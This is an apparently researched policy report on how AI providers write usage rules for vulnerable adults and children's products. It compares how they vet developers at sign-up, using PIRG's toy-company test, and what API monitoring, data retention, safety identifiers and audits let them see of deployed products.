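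An earlier version of Microsoft's rules, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, prohibited chatbots that were erotic, romantic or "used for companionship purposes". By April 2025 Microsoft had dropped companionship from the list but kept the ban on erotic and romantic chatbots. Microsoft and OpenAI sell many of the same models under different rules, so a company that wants to offer a romantic chatbot on one of those models has a reason to buy from OpenAI.

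Microsoft also has the most carefully drafted clause on exploitation. Customers must not exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation with the aim "or the effect" of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, nobody has to prove that the customer meant to take advantage of anyone. But the clause does not mention grief or loneliness, and it would be hard to class either as a disability or a social situation.

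### Simulating the dead

In 2021 OpenAI ended API access for Project December after a dispute over OpenAI's conditions. Jason Rohrer had created the chatbot service, which some people used to simulate dead relatives. At the time, OpenAI reviewed applications before launch and set conditions based on their use. It had added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to its guidelines in March 2021, and in November it revised its lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed.

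OpenAI's current policies would not clearly prohibit this kind of service. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A dead man can't consent, but his widow typed in his old messages herself and knows he is dead, so the rule may not apply. It is also unclear whether a likeness includes a writing style, since OpenAI's examples are a photorealistic image and a voice.

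Google is the only one of these companies to mention the dead. It bans impersonating an individual "(living or dead)" without disclosure and in order to deceive. A service that simulates a widow's husband would comply if it told her what it was. Anthropic prohibits impersonating real people to mislead others, but permits clearly disclosed fiction. The simulated husband might count as fiction, though the widow may not experience it that way.

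Microsoft would probably refuse the service, since it bans chatbots that are "personas of specific people without their explicit consent". The deployer could not meet that condition unless the husband agreed before he died. Microsoft also bars deployers from letting end users create their own chatbots without oversight, which would affect a service where mourners build the persona themselves. But the consent rule protects the person imitated. If the husband had agreed, it would not require anyone to consider whether talking to the copy every evening was good for his widow.

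None of these policies mentions bereavement. Anthropic and Microsoft mention disability in their rules against exploitation and discrimination. Neither company names older people, although "age" in their exploitation rules must include them. Anthropic's examples for its exploitation rule are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection, so the rule seems aimed mainly at financial abuse.

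### The device for people with dementia

A talking device that only chats raises few issues under the medical rules. If it reminds a woman to take the tablets her doctor prescribed, it is carrying out a decision the doctor has already made, which Anthropic exempts from review. If she says she feels dizzy and asks whether to skip a tablet, an answer would be medical advice. Anthropic would require a qualified person to review that answer first, and Google would not permit it. The maker's safest choice is to have the device refer every such question to a carer, and to test that it does so when she asks indirectly.

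The rules become stricter if the device controls equipment. The human control that Anthropic requires for robots also applies to equipment that administers a drug or operates locks that could confine a person. If the model can lock the front door at night because the woman tends to wander, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the lock must go into a safe state if the connection to Claude fails. For medicines, the equipment itself must enforce the maximum dose, whatever the model outputs. These precautions are sensible and would make the device much more expensive than a speaker that only talks. Google tells customers not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work in healthcare.

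Disclosure works poorly for a user with dementia. A notice at the start of a session meets Anthropic's minimum, but ten minutes later she may have forgotten it and mistaken the voice for her daughter's. If the device plays along, it may break Anthropic's separate ban on impersonating people to convince someone they are talking to a human. Microsoft's standard is more demanding here because it depends on whether users are likely to be deceived. A notice that works for most adults may not meet that standard for her, in which case the device would have to repeat it often.

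Anthropic's usage policy prohibits tracking a person's location or movements without that person's consent, with an exception for consumer apps where the user has opted in. The daughter may want an alert when her mother leaves the house, but her mother may no longer understand what she is agreeing to. Anthropic does not specify in the policy whether the daughter or a legal guardian may consent for her in that case, so the rule could block one of the product's more useful safety features.

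The hardest question the woman asks may be when her husband, who died eight years ago, will be home. If the device tells her he is dead, she may grieve as though she had just heard the news, and she may ask again later that day. If it says he is out, it deceives her. Anthropic prohibits deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm, but that doesn't cover a lie meant to comfort her, and no provider offers guidance on which answer to give. The deployer has to decide, preferably with the family and someone who knows dementia care.

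### Why adult vulnerability is hard to write into a rule

Providers can use age to define who counts as a child, though it can be hard to verify. Vulnerability in adults has no such clear marker, and an adult can become vulnerable and recover several times. A woman might use a general chatbot for recipes for two years, rely on it heavily for three months after her son dies, and then go back to recipes. A check when she opened her account would have found nothing unusual, and a permanent label applied during those three months would soon be wrong.

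Vulnerability is also private, so to treat the woman differently, the deployer would have to ask about her mental health or infer it from what she writes, and many people would object to either. The providers' rules also limit such inferences. Microsoft prohibits customers from inferring emotional states from characteristics such as facial expressions and speech patterns, so a device on its platform may not be used to detect distress in a user's voice. Anthropic allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI restricts it only in workplaces and education. Even when a company learns that someone is in danger, it may hesitate to act. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases in ChatGPT to the police, out of respect for people's privacy.

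Adults also have a claim to make their own choices, even ones that others think unwise. OpenAI says its usage policies are meant to keep people safe while "maximizing your control" over how you use its tools. A lonely man of seventy may know exactly what a companion app is and still prefer it to being alone. If a provider banned the app because some users become dependent, it would take away something he values to protect people who may be quite unlike him. Requiring the app to screen out lonely people would exclude the customers who want it most.

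Rules based on use avoid much of this difficulty. A ban on unsupervised medical advice protects the depressed man without anyone needing to know he is depressed. But such rules miss ordinary replies that are dangerous only to some people, such as the weight-loss advice that Kempermann and colleagues found unsafe for someone recovering from anorexia. They also restrict advice that healthy adults could use safely.

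These difficulties are good reasons not to make a general chatbot sort its adult users into groups, but much weaker reasons to have no rules for products that companies design for a known group. Companies that make dementia devices or sell simulated conversations with the dead know who will use their products, just as toymakers do. A provider could require such companies to consult specialists, repeat the AI disclosure, plan for crises and give families a way to report problems, without having to identify vulnerable users of other products. Anthropic already takes roughly this approach to organisations that serve minors.

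## Do providers check who a product is for before granting access?

In early 2026, PIRG researchers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and only Anthropic asked whether they were making something for children. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results at the start of March in the report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*.

### Signing up as a toymaker

The researchers registered as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, and most of the providers required only an email address, a credit card and acceptance of the terms. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. Anyone who read the company's name could have guessed that it was, so presumably software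 alone handled the other four applications.

Once they had access, the researchers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of NBC News's article on the study, identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's question therefore didn't stop the researchers, but Anthropic had no reason to stop them, since it allows children's products that have safeguards. The result is more awkward for Google, which bars products for under-18s but still let a company with "Toy" in its name build one.

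These bears are limited evidence, because they were fifteen-minute prototypes and no child talked to them. A provider might notice a real toy once thousands of children were using it, but a real toymaker would sign up in the same way. Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors provide for periodic audits and do not mention approval before launch, so even the provider that asks who a product is for may not look at a finished toy until children have it.

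NBC's reporters also found that Anthropic requires organisations to agree to extra terms on products for minors when they sign up, but never shows those terms to developers who register as "individuals". Someone building a bedtime-story app alone could truthfully register as an individual and release the app without learning that Anthropic has guidelines for such products.

OpenAI responded that "minors deserve strong protections", that its policies apply to every developer who uses its API, and that it runs classifiers and acts against developers who break the rules. All of these measures take effect after a developer has access, whereas PIRG criticized what happens before. Anthropic told NBC that it limits its own users to adults because young people are at higher risk of bad outcomes when they talk to chatbots, and pointed to its rules for developers. That risk is a good reason to ask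 developers about children, as Anthropic does, and to check what they build afterwards. Google and xAI did not reply to NBC.

PIRG later described the results a little too broadly. *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (Giese, 2026) reposts an email in which PIRG told supporters that AI companies do "almost no vetting" of developers and that a company may build a talking toy as long as it adds safeguards. The first claim is fair for four of the five providers. The second is wrong about Google, which has a strict rule but did not ask the question that would have shown PIRG was about to break it.

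### How many toys run on these models?

PIRG also searched online shops for toys whose sellers named the AI model inside. Sellers said more than 20 toys used OpenAI's models, five used Google's, and some used Anthropic's or xAI's at least in part.

Those claims are weak evidence of what the toys contain. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, and others claimed to use both OpenAI and Google. The second claim could be true, since a toy's software can switch between models, but sellers also have an obvious reason to print a famous name on the box. FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after OpenAI had revoked its access, and OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access had not been restored. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. A toymaker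 can also buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft without using OpenAI's own sign-up page.

The count could also be too low, because a toymaker doesn't have to advertise its supplier. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Tammy Duckworth reported that a quick search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned over 2,000 hits (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). Many of those hits may be duplicates or toys without a language model. Still, PIRG's two dozen are probably a small part of the market, and nobody outside the companies can say which models the rest use.

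Providers could use their customer records to identify some of the toys that run on their models. This would be easier if they had asked each customer at sign-up what it was making, because the name on an account often differs from the name on the toy. For now, parents can check only the packaging to find out which model a toy uses. Cross told Landymore that the public has an interest in knowing which model it is talking to.

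These doubts don't affect the sign-up test, because the researchers ran it themselves and didn't rely on toymakers' claims about their suppliers. Four large providers gave "PIRG AI Toy Inc." access without asking about its toys.

### When OpenAI approved apps one by one

OpenAI used to require far more of developers. When it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, applicants filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Gets a Little Bit More Open* (2021), developers had to wait for OpenAI to review them before they could experiment with the model. A developer who then built something needed a second approval before releasing it to the public.

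The check at product launch involved far fewer cases than the check at sign-up. By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 but had produced only a little over 300 apps, according to OpenAI figures in VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Most people who sign up for a model never release a product, which is one reason to ask about children at launch as well as at sign-up.

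OpenAI removed these checks in stages over about a year. On 18 November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, saying its progress on safeguards made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). The safeguards included a free content filter for developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021). OpenAI said it could still review apps before launch. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their apps but could launch without waiting for an answer, provided they followed the rules. Fifteen days later, OpenAI stopped asking developers to register their apps.

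OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead, according to a company explanation that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI believed this would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". TechPlugged's *OpenAI will allow developers to include ChatGPT into their applications* likewise describes a "mostly automated approach" in place of approval before launch.

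The claim about effectiveness is plausible, because a reviewer sees only a description and perhaps a demonstration, while monitoring covers what people actually do with the app, including months after launch. But review let OpenAI set conditions before anyone was at risk. OpenAI's dispute with Project December, the service that some people used to simulate dead relatives, was over such conditions, which OpenAI could write only because it knew what the service was for. The explanation also doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave to safety and how much to winning developers, since both favored the same decision.

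OpenAI could have kept registration when it stopped reviewing apps. Reviewing every app takes staff, and the number of apps was about to grow enormously, but registering one takes the developer a few minutes and the provider almost no time. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children. Until 9 November 2022, OpenAI had information it could have used to start such a list.

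In the same forum thread, the developer asked whether OpenAI now allowed apps that require each user to supply their own API key, the code that identifies and bills an account. Another member replied that nobody had a definitive answer. Registration would not have solved the problem with such apps, because each user signs up with the provider directly. If the provider asks whether a product is for children, the question goes to a parent who has no product, and the company that made the app never has to answer it.

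### What cybersecurity customers have to prove

Anthropic now runs a much stricter check than OpenAI's old one, but it is for customers who do security work. Claude normally blocks some requests to attack software, because the same request could come from a criminal or a professional tester. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic relaxes those blocks for customers whose identity and work it has checked.

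An individual applicant shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Both describe the work they intend to do with Claude. The programme has three tiers, and the evidence gets harder to produce as the tools get more dangerous. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle tier covers authorised attempts to break into computer systems. To qualify for it, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply proof of recent client work. The top tier covers targets such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

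The approval is tied to the use the customer declared. It covers work on the customer's own systems, and each product or service it sells to others needs a separate application. In that application, the customer must explain what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it, and name an officer who signs off on it. Anthropic can remove a customer that serves others without this approval. It accepts such products only if their users can't direct the model or see its raw output, and it isn't yet taking applications for products whose users can prompt the model. Anthropic's rules for children's products involve no comparable application, even though a child prompts the model every time they talk to a toy bear.

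Anthropic can also enforce the limits in software. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an approved organisation's grant works only in the workspaces (separate areas of its account) that the organisation chooses. A company can therefore have relaxed safeguards for its security team and ordinary ones for its public app. The programme is also open to customers who buy Claude through a cloud company. They can link their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts to Anthropic's verification site, although access through Amazon Bedrock is still limited. Providers can therefore still check who a product is for when another company resells their models, though resale makes this harder.

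The process also doesn't have to take long. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest tier in two days, on a customer-facing product in about a week, and on the middle tier in two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying middle-tier decisions. A week's wait is a minor inconvenience to a company designing, manufacturing and shipping a plush toy, but it would matter more to someone trying out an idea over a weekend.

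OpenAI also requires separate approval for some models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it trained for authorised security testing, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes including approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and "clarified protections" for children and teenagers.

The difference is partly due to the kind of harm involved. A working attack on banking software can hurt many people at once, while a bad answer from a toy usually puts one child at risk. That justifies lighter checks for toys, but it doesn't seem to justify asking toy makers nothing.

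Incentives are the bigger obstacle to copying the programme. A security tester applies because Claude blocks their work until Anthropic approves them. A toymaker has no such reason, because ordinary access already gives it all it needs to build a talking bear. To give the toymaker the same reason to apply, a provider would have to withhold something, for example by training its model to refuse to act as a young child's companion unless the account had approval. The model would then sometimes refuse a parent who wanted a bedtime story in the voice of a bear. A provider could instead offer benefits to developers who declare that their product is for children, such as a tested child-safety system prompt or quick help when something goes wrong.

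### What would a question at sign-up achieve?

Asking on the sign-up page whether a product will have users under 18, then plainly stating the rule, would help most with deployers who are careless or badly informed. If the sellers of the five toys advertised as running on Google's models were telling the truth, their own advertising showed that they had broken Google's terms. People trying to deceive a supplier don't usually put the evidence in a product listing, so it seems more likely that the sellers had never read the terms or didn't expect anyone to enforce them. The sign-up question would have informed those who hadn't read the terms, with little effort from Google.

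The provider would also know from the answers which customers to check. Anthropic can only carry out its audits of organisations that serve minors if it knows which ones they are. With a list, it could also warn every customer with a product for children when testers find a new kind of failure in one toy.

The question does much less to stop a dishonest deployer, because a toymaker can simply tick "no". The false answer would clearly breach the contract, and the toymaker could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules. But it loses very little if the penalty is a closed account and it can open another with a new email address and card. The record of its answer becomes useful when the provider also knows who the customer is. A business registration number is harder to replace than an email address, though a determined customer can register a new company. Anthropic asks security customers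 for both their identity and their purpose, and each check would be much weaker without the other.

An honest answer can also go out of date. A company may sign up to build a language app for adults and add a children's mode a year later, or use the same account for a tax assistant and a talking toy. Anthropic deals with this in its security programme by approving each product separately. For children's products, a provider could use a lighter version and ask customers to declare each product at launch, update the entry if the audience changes and confirm it once a year. Some customers would forget, and the provider would need to decide how persistently to follow up.

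The wording of the question matters too, as it does in the providers' rules. Asking whether a product is "for minors" would miss a general chat app that teenagers happen to like. The provider could catch that app by asking whether minors are likely to use it, but developers often don't know who their users will be before launch, and cautious ones would say yes for almost every product. The provider would then have a list so full of general-purpose apps that it wouldn't help identify products made for children, such as toys.

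Whether customers admit that a product is for children depends partly on what happens when they do. If admitting it brings audits and stricter filters, an honest toymaker faces a burden that a dishonest competitor avoids. Google would have to refuse a toymaker that answered truthfully, so one that had already designed its product around Gemini would be tempted to lie. Rachel Franz of the child advocacy group Fairplay told NBC that AI companies must scrutinise their customers better to ensure that nobody uses their models in children's products. A provider that adopted her position would need much stronger checks than a question, because every toymaker that still wanted access would have a reason to hide what it was making. Anthropic can expect more honest answers because it allows these products.

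A company that checks the finished product doesn't have to rely as much on candour. On 3 December 2026, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing the kind of screening it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Ten days earlier, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) had covered PIRG's latest toy tests. A retailer can have someone talk to a toy before selling it, but a provider at sign-up has only the customer's description of a product that may not exist yet. Amazon's screening covers only what Amazon sells, though, and a toymaker can sell from its own website.

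The provider's advantage is that it can keep using the answer after launch. OpenAI treated monitoring as a replacement for registration, but the two work better together. Without information about the product, a classifier has no basis for flagging a helpful reply to "where are the matches?" If the provider has recorded that the account belongs to a toymaker whose customers are four to eight years old, it can apply a stricter standard to the same reply.

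## What can a provider see once the product is in use?

When a child talks to a toy bear that uses a provider's model, the provider's computers process everything the toymaker sends to the model. Software can check a message as it passes through and then discard it. If the provider stores the message, it can compare that message with later ones, and an employee may be able to read it. How much a provider can learn about a children's product therefore depends heavily on what it keeps, and that varies with the model, the contract and the company selling access.

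### Which conversations does a provider keep?

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies from its API for up to 30 days, along with data derived from them, such as classifier results. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

OpenAI's retention rules vary by service. If the toymaker uses a separate OpenAI service for each step of a conversation, OpenAI keeps nothing from the one that turns the child's speech into text. It does log the text sent to the model, the model's answer and the request to read that answer aloud. Not storing recordings of children protects their privacy, but it also means OpenAI doesn't keep the best clue to the speaker's age. If the toymaker instead uses the Realtime API, which handles live speech in a single service, the usual 30-day retention period applies.

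Anthropic keeps less from most of its models. According to *API and data retention*, part of its developer documentation, it does not retain prompts and outputs by default, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes automatic deletion within 30 days. According to both, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers flag it. It may keep the classifier scores for seven years.

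The rules are stricter for the models that Anthropic considers most open to serious misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The company normally keeps all prompts and replies for these models for at least 30 days, so that it can catch misuse that only becomes visible across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A toy that tells bedtime stories has little need for such a powerful model, and its maker would probably choose something faster and cheaper. Anthropic's fullest records are therefore unlikely to include conversations from many toys.

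Under its abuse monitoring policy for the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, any context the developer adds, and the model's output for 55 days. The current Gemini terms specify only "a limited period of time". On its cloud platform, Google logs prompts to most Gemini models only if a classifier has found something suspicious.

| How the deployer gets the model | What the provider or reseller keeps by default | For how long |
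|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, replies and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | Flagged conversations; other content not at all or only briefly | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and replies | At least 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and output | 55 days under the abuse monitoring policy |
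| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts under investigation | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and several GPT models | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days |

Google states that it logs paid traffic's prompts and responses "solely for detecting and preventing violations of the Prohibited Use Policy" and for disclosures required by law. Its ban on products for under-18s is in a separate document, the API terms. On a strict reading, Google has promised not to search its paying customers' logs, which would best show who uses an app, for evidence that the app serves children. It may read its own terms more loosely, and it could still use other information, such as the name on the account.

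Developers on Google's free tier get less privacy. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google's reviewers may read their traffic to improve its products. Google first disconnects the text from the developer's account and project, so a reviewer who realised that a small child was asking the questions would have no direct way to tell which product the child was using.

### How flags add up

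A classifier scores each message on how likely or serious a violation is, and the provider chooses the score at which to act. Lowering that threshold catches more real violations but also flags more harmless messages.

Providers rarely act against a business customer over a single flagged request. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and if a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. The customer usually has seven days before it loses access to the model. Google's abuse monitoring policy provides for a manual review when a project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity".

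Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors refer to a "high violation rate" but do not define it. It could mean the share of all messages that a classifier flags, or the share that staff confirm as violations. Under either definition, a popular toy could give a hundred dangerous answers a month and still have a very low rate if it also told a million harmless stories. If Anthropic counted violations instead, large companies would look worse than small ones because more children use their products.

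What counts as a violation also matters. Anthropic's detection systems exist to enforce its Usage Policy, and a toy that gives a five-year-old clear instructions for running a hot bath violates none of the policy's prohibitions. Unless Anthropic applies a stricter standard to that account, those instructions won't raise the toymaker's violation rate.

Human reviewers see only a small part of this traffic. Anthropic says its staff cannot, by default, read conversations with the Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can get access when, for example, an automated system has flagged the content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Google's reviewers follow set guidelines to confirm or correct the classifier's decision. These limits protect the privacy of ordinary users, but they also make it unlikely that anyone will read a conversation the software did not flag.

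Anthropic's enforcement figures give a rough idea of how often its decisions are wrong. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. That isn't an error rate for the classifiers, because most banned users didn't appeal, and those who did may have had better cases. The figures also don't separate business customers from people using the Claude app.

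### Tracing a problem to one end user

A provider may see ten thousand conversations from one toymaker and be unable to tell which came from the same child, unless the toymaker sends a safety identifier with each request. To create the identifier, the toymaker hashes its own number for each customer, which means running it through a formula that always produces the same scrambled code from the same number. The provider can then connect one person's messages without learning their name.

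User identifiers also let the provider block one person without cutting off everyone else. Under its rules for cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a whole organisation's access over suspicious activity if the organisation sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. With GPT-5, OpenAI can also hold back a reply to a suspicious user while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks the identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. The deployer then has to stop the person from opening another account.

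Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires deployers to send identifiers, though Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says they let Anthropic locate violations more precisely. Identifiers can also pass through a reseller. Vercel gives developers access to many companies' models through one service, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how it forwards the identifier with each request, including when Amazon or Microsoft serves an OpenAI model. For people who haven't signed in, Vercel suggests using a session identifier. That identifier would change with the next session, so the provider could not follow the same person from one day to the next.

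Identifiers work less well for toys than for most apps. If two sisters share a toy bear, the identifier stands for the bear or their parents' account and mixes both girls' conversations. More importantly, providers designed this system for end users who misuse a product. According to its guidance on GPT-5, OpenAI may currently restrict identifiers over suspicious biological or chemical activity. If a bear tells a child where to find matches, however, the fault lies with the product, and blocking that child's identifier would leave the product unchanged for every other child.

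The codes could still help a provider protect children and vulnerable adults. If similar bad answers went to hundreds of different codes, the provider would know that the problem was in the product and not in one unusual conversation. If increasingly desperate messages came from one code every night for three weeks, the provider could link them. In both cases it would need to have kept the messages, or at least their scores.

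### Can a provider tell who is talking?

The identifier lets the provider see that several messages came from one user, but not how old that user is. The rest of the API request may not reveal the audience either. A system prompt that tells the model to be "Barnaby, a cheerful bear who loves stories" could belong to a toddler's toy or to an app that helps parents invent bedtime stories. If the toymaker includes the child's age in the prompt, the provider could find the product with a simple search.

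Providers could try to infer a user's age from the conversation. Young children use short sentences and talk about their teachers, their toys and being sent to bed. But adults learning English also use short sentences, and an articulate fourteen-year-old may write like an adult. A toy may also give a child a dangerous answer after only a few sentences, when there is little text from which to infer age.

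It should be much easier to recognise a children's product than an individual child. One question about dinosaurs is almost no evidence that the user is a child, but if thousands of people ask about dinosaurs, bedtime and whether their bear can come to school through the same customer's account, the provider can be fairly confident that the product is used by children. This works best for toys and other products used almost entirely by children. In a general chat app, teenagers' messages would be mixed with those of many more adults.

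Even in its own app, a provider may know a user's age only from what the user reports. In March 2026, Common Sense Media noted that Anthropic's minimum age of 18 for Claude relied on this kind of self-reporting. When Claude runs inside another company's product, Anthropic doesn't handle user registration, so it doesn't have even a self-reported age unless the deployer passes it on.

A classifier can look for direct statements by adults that they want to die, but other signs of distress depend on earlier messages. Asking how to find a new home for a cat may suggest a risk of suicide if it follows a month of messages about feeling hopeless. In a therapy app, flags for distress would mostly identify the people the app was made for, so the provider would have to assess the chatbot's replies instead, including any questions it should have asked but didn't.

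OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe how they monitor API traffic but don't give error rates for their classifiers. Outsiders can't work out from those descriptions how many children or people in distress the systems would miss, or how many other users they would wrongly flag.

### Why a good classifier can still be wrong most of the time

Error rates matter more than they may seem to, because children's products are probably a small minority of the accounts on a large API. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business accounts, of which 200 serve children. Its classifier correctly identifies 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

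The classifier finds 180 of the 200 children's products. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800 accounts, which is 196. Of the 376 flags, 180, or 48%, are correct. The classifier labels about 98% of accounts correctly, yet more than half of the companies it flags don't serve children, because companies that don't serve children outnumber those that do by 49 to 1.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the provider could reduce that rate from 2% to 0.5%, it would wrongly flag 49 accounts, and 79% of its flags would be correct. At 5%, it would wrongly flag 490 accounts, and 27% of its flags would be correct.

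A classifier with these error rates would be useful for deciding which customers to ask about their audience, but suspending every flagged account would seriously harm innocent customers. At half an hour each, one employee could check the 376 accounts by hand in about five weeks, and many would take less time because the company's website shows what it sells.

Asking companies at sign-up whether they serve children would improve the result further. If 150 of the 200 that do said so truthfully, the classifier would have to find only the other 50. It would catch 45 of them and still wrongly flag 196 accounts. The provider would have found 195 of the 200 children's products instead of 180, and its staff would have 241 accounts to check instead of 376, although fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

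Individual messages are a much harder problem. Suppose a toymaker has sold 1,000 bears, each bear sends a child 50 messages a day, and one message in a thousand is unsuitable. A classifier with the same error rates would catch 45 of the 50 unsuitable messages each day and wrongly flag 999 of the other 49,950. The toymaker would receive about 1,044 flags a day, compared with about 1,000 for the maker of an equally popular toy that never said anything unsuitable.

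The two toys would have almost the same share of flagged messages, at 2.1% and 2.0%. A provider would need a far more precise classifier, or people to check a sample of the flags, to tell them apart by violation rate. Extreme content is easier to measure this way because its signs are much clearer, so a classifier can make fewer false flags. The method is weakest for the mildly unsuitable answers that testers have often found in toys.

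### When the provider keeps nothing

Under zero data retention, the provider can still run its classifiers while it processes a request, but it normally can't review the conversation afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers for this arrangement individually, and OpenAI makes those customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

A company that serves vulnerable people has good reasons to want a provider that doesn't store its users' conversations. A therapy patient may not want a technology company to keep an account of her illness, and parents may feel the same about their child's conversations with a toy. A provider also can't lose conversations in a security breach if it never stored them. But without those records, it is harder for the provider to notice that a product is harming people.

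A provider's view of customers with zero data retention is most limited when danger develops gradually. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately. A classifier might judge each of a lonely man's messages harmless and miss that he had stopped mentioning other people.

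OpenAI's proposed solution is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026. The customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them. If the software finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff don't see the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share more with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

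Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage and sends flags directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including some in banking and healthcare.

These systems suit a bank that wants to find out whether someone has stolen an employee's login. They would work less well for a toymaker with poor safeguards, because the evidence would go to the company responsible for the failure. Anthropic says the patterns its system looks for include signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't mention unsuitable conversations with children, though the same design could presumably look for them.

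Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its policies. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it has a legal duty to report. These exceptions help only when a classifier detects the problem. If a classifier doesn't flag an answer that tells a child how to run a hot bath, the provider will have no record of it to review after the child gets hurt.

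Storing data locally to protect privacy can also reduce monitoring. If a European toymaker wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe, it must first get approval for one of several retention arrangements. Most of these either keep conversations out of OpenAI's ordinary logs or bar its staff from reading them, unless the law requires it. A parent might reasonably welcome both local storage and close monitoring, but OpenAI's options make that combination difficult.

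When a deployer uses the version of Claude that Google manages, Google holds the records, as Amazon does on Bedrock. But Google requires customers using Claude Fable 5 to share their retained conversations with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google says that it and the model's maker both use automated tools to examine logged conversations with the advanced Claude and GPT models it resells.

The customer's size can also affect what a provider sees. By default, Google does not log prompts to most Gemini models for abuse monitoring if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which a large company is more likely to negotiate than a two-person startup. A major consumer brand's Gemini app could therefore reach far more teenagers than a startup's, while Google would have fewer records of what the app told them.

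### What would an audit find?

An audit could find problems that automated monitoring misses, but Anthropic reveals very little about how its audits work. It promises periodic audits of organisations serving minors without saying how often it will do them, how it chooses the organisations, or whether it tests their products. *System Trust and Reporting* includes figures on bans, appeals and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but none on audits of children's products. Anthropic may have audited some organisations without publishing the results, but the promise alone is weak evidence that anyone has examined a particular toy.

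OpenAI and Google don't describe a comparable programme in their documents on API monitoring, though Google bans the products such a programme would cover.

The easiest audit would be a review of documents. Anthropic could check whether the toymaker's website states that the company complies with child privacy law, and ask the toymaker to describe its age checks and filters. This would catch a company that had never read the guidelines, but it couldn't show whether the filters worked.

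Anthropic could instead read a sample of conversations to see what children asked and what the toy answered, including replies that no classifier had flagged. But for most Claude models, Anthropic may not have kept those conversations, and a sample of only the flagged ones would miss whatever the classifier missed. Anthropic could ask the toymaker for any records it had kept, but a company worried about losing its account would be tempted to choose flattering examples.

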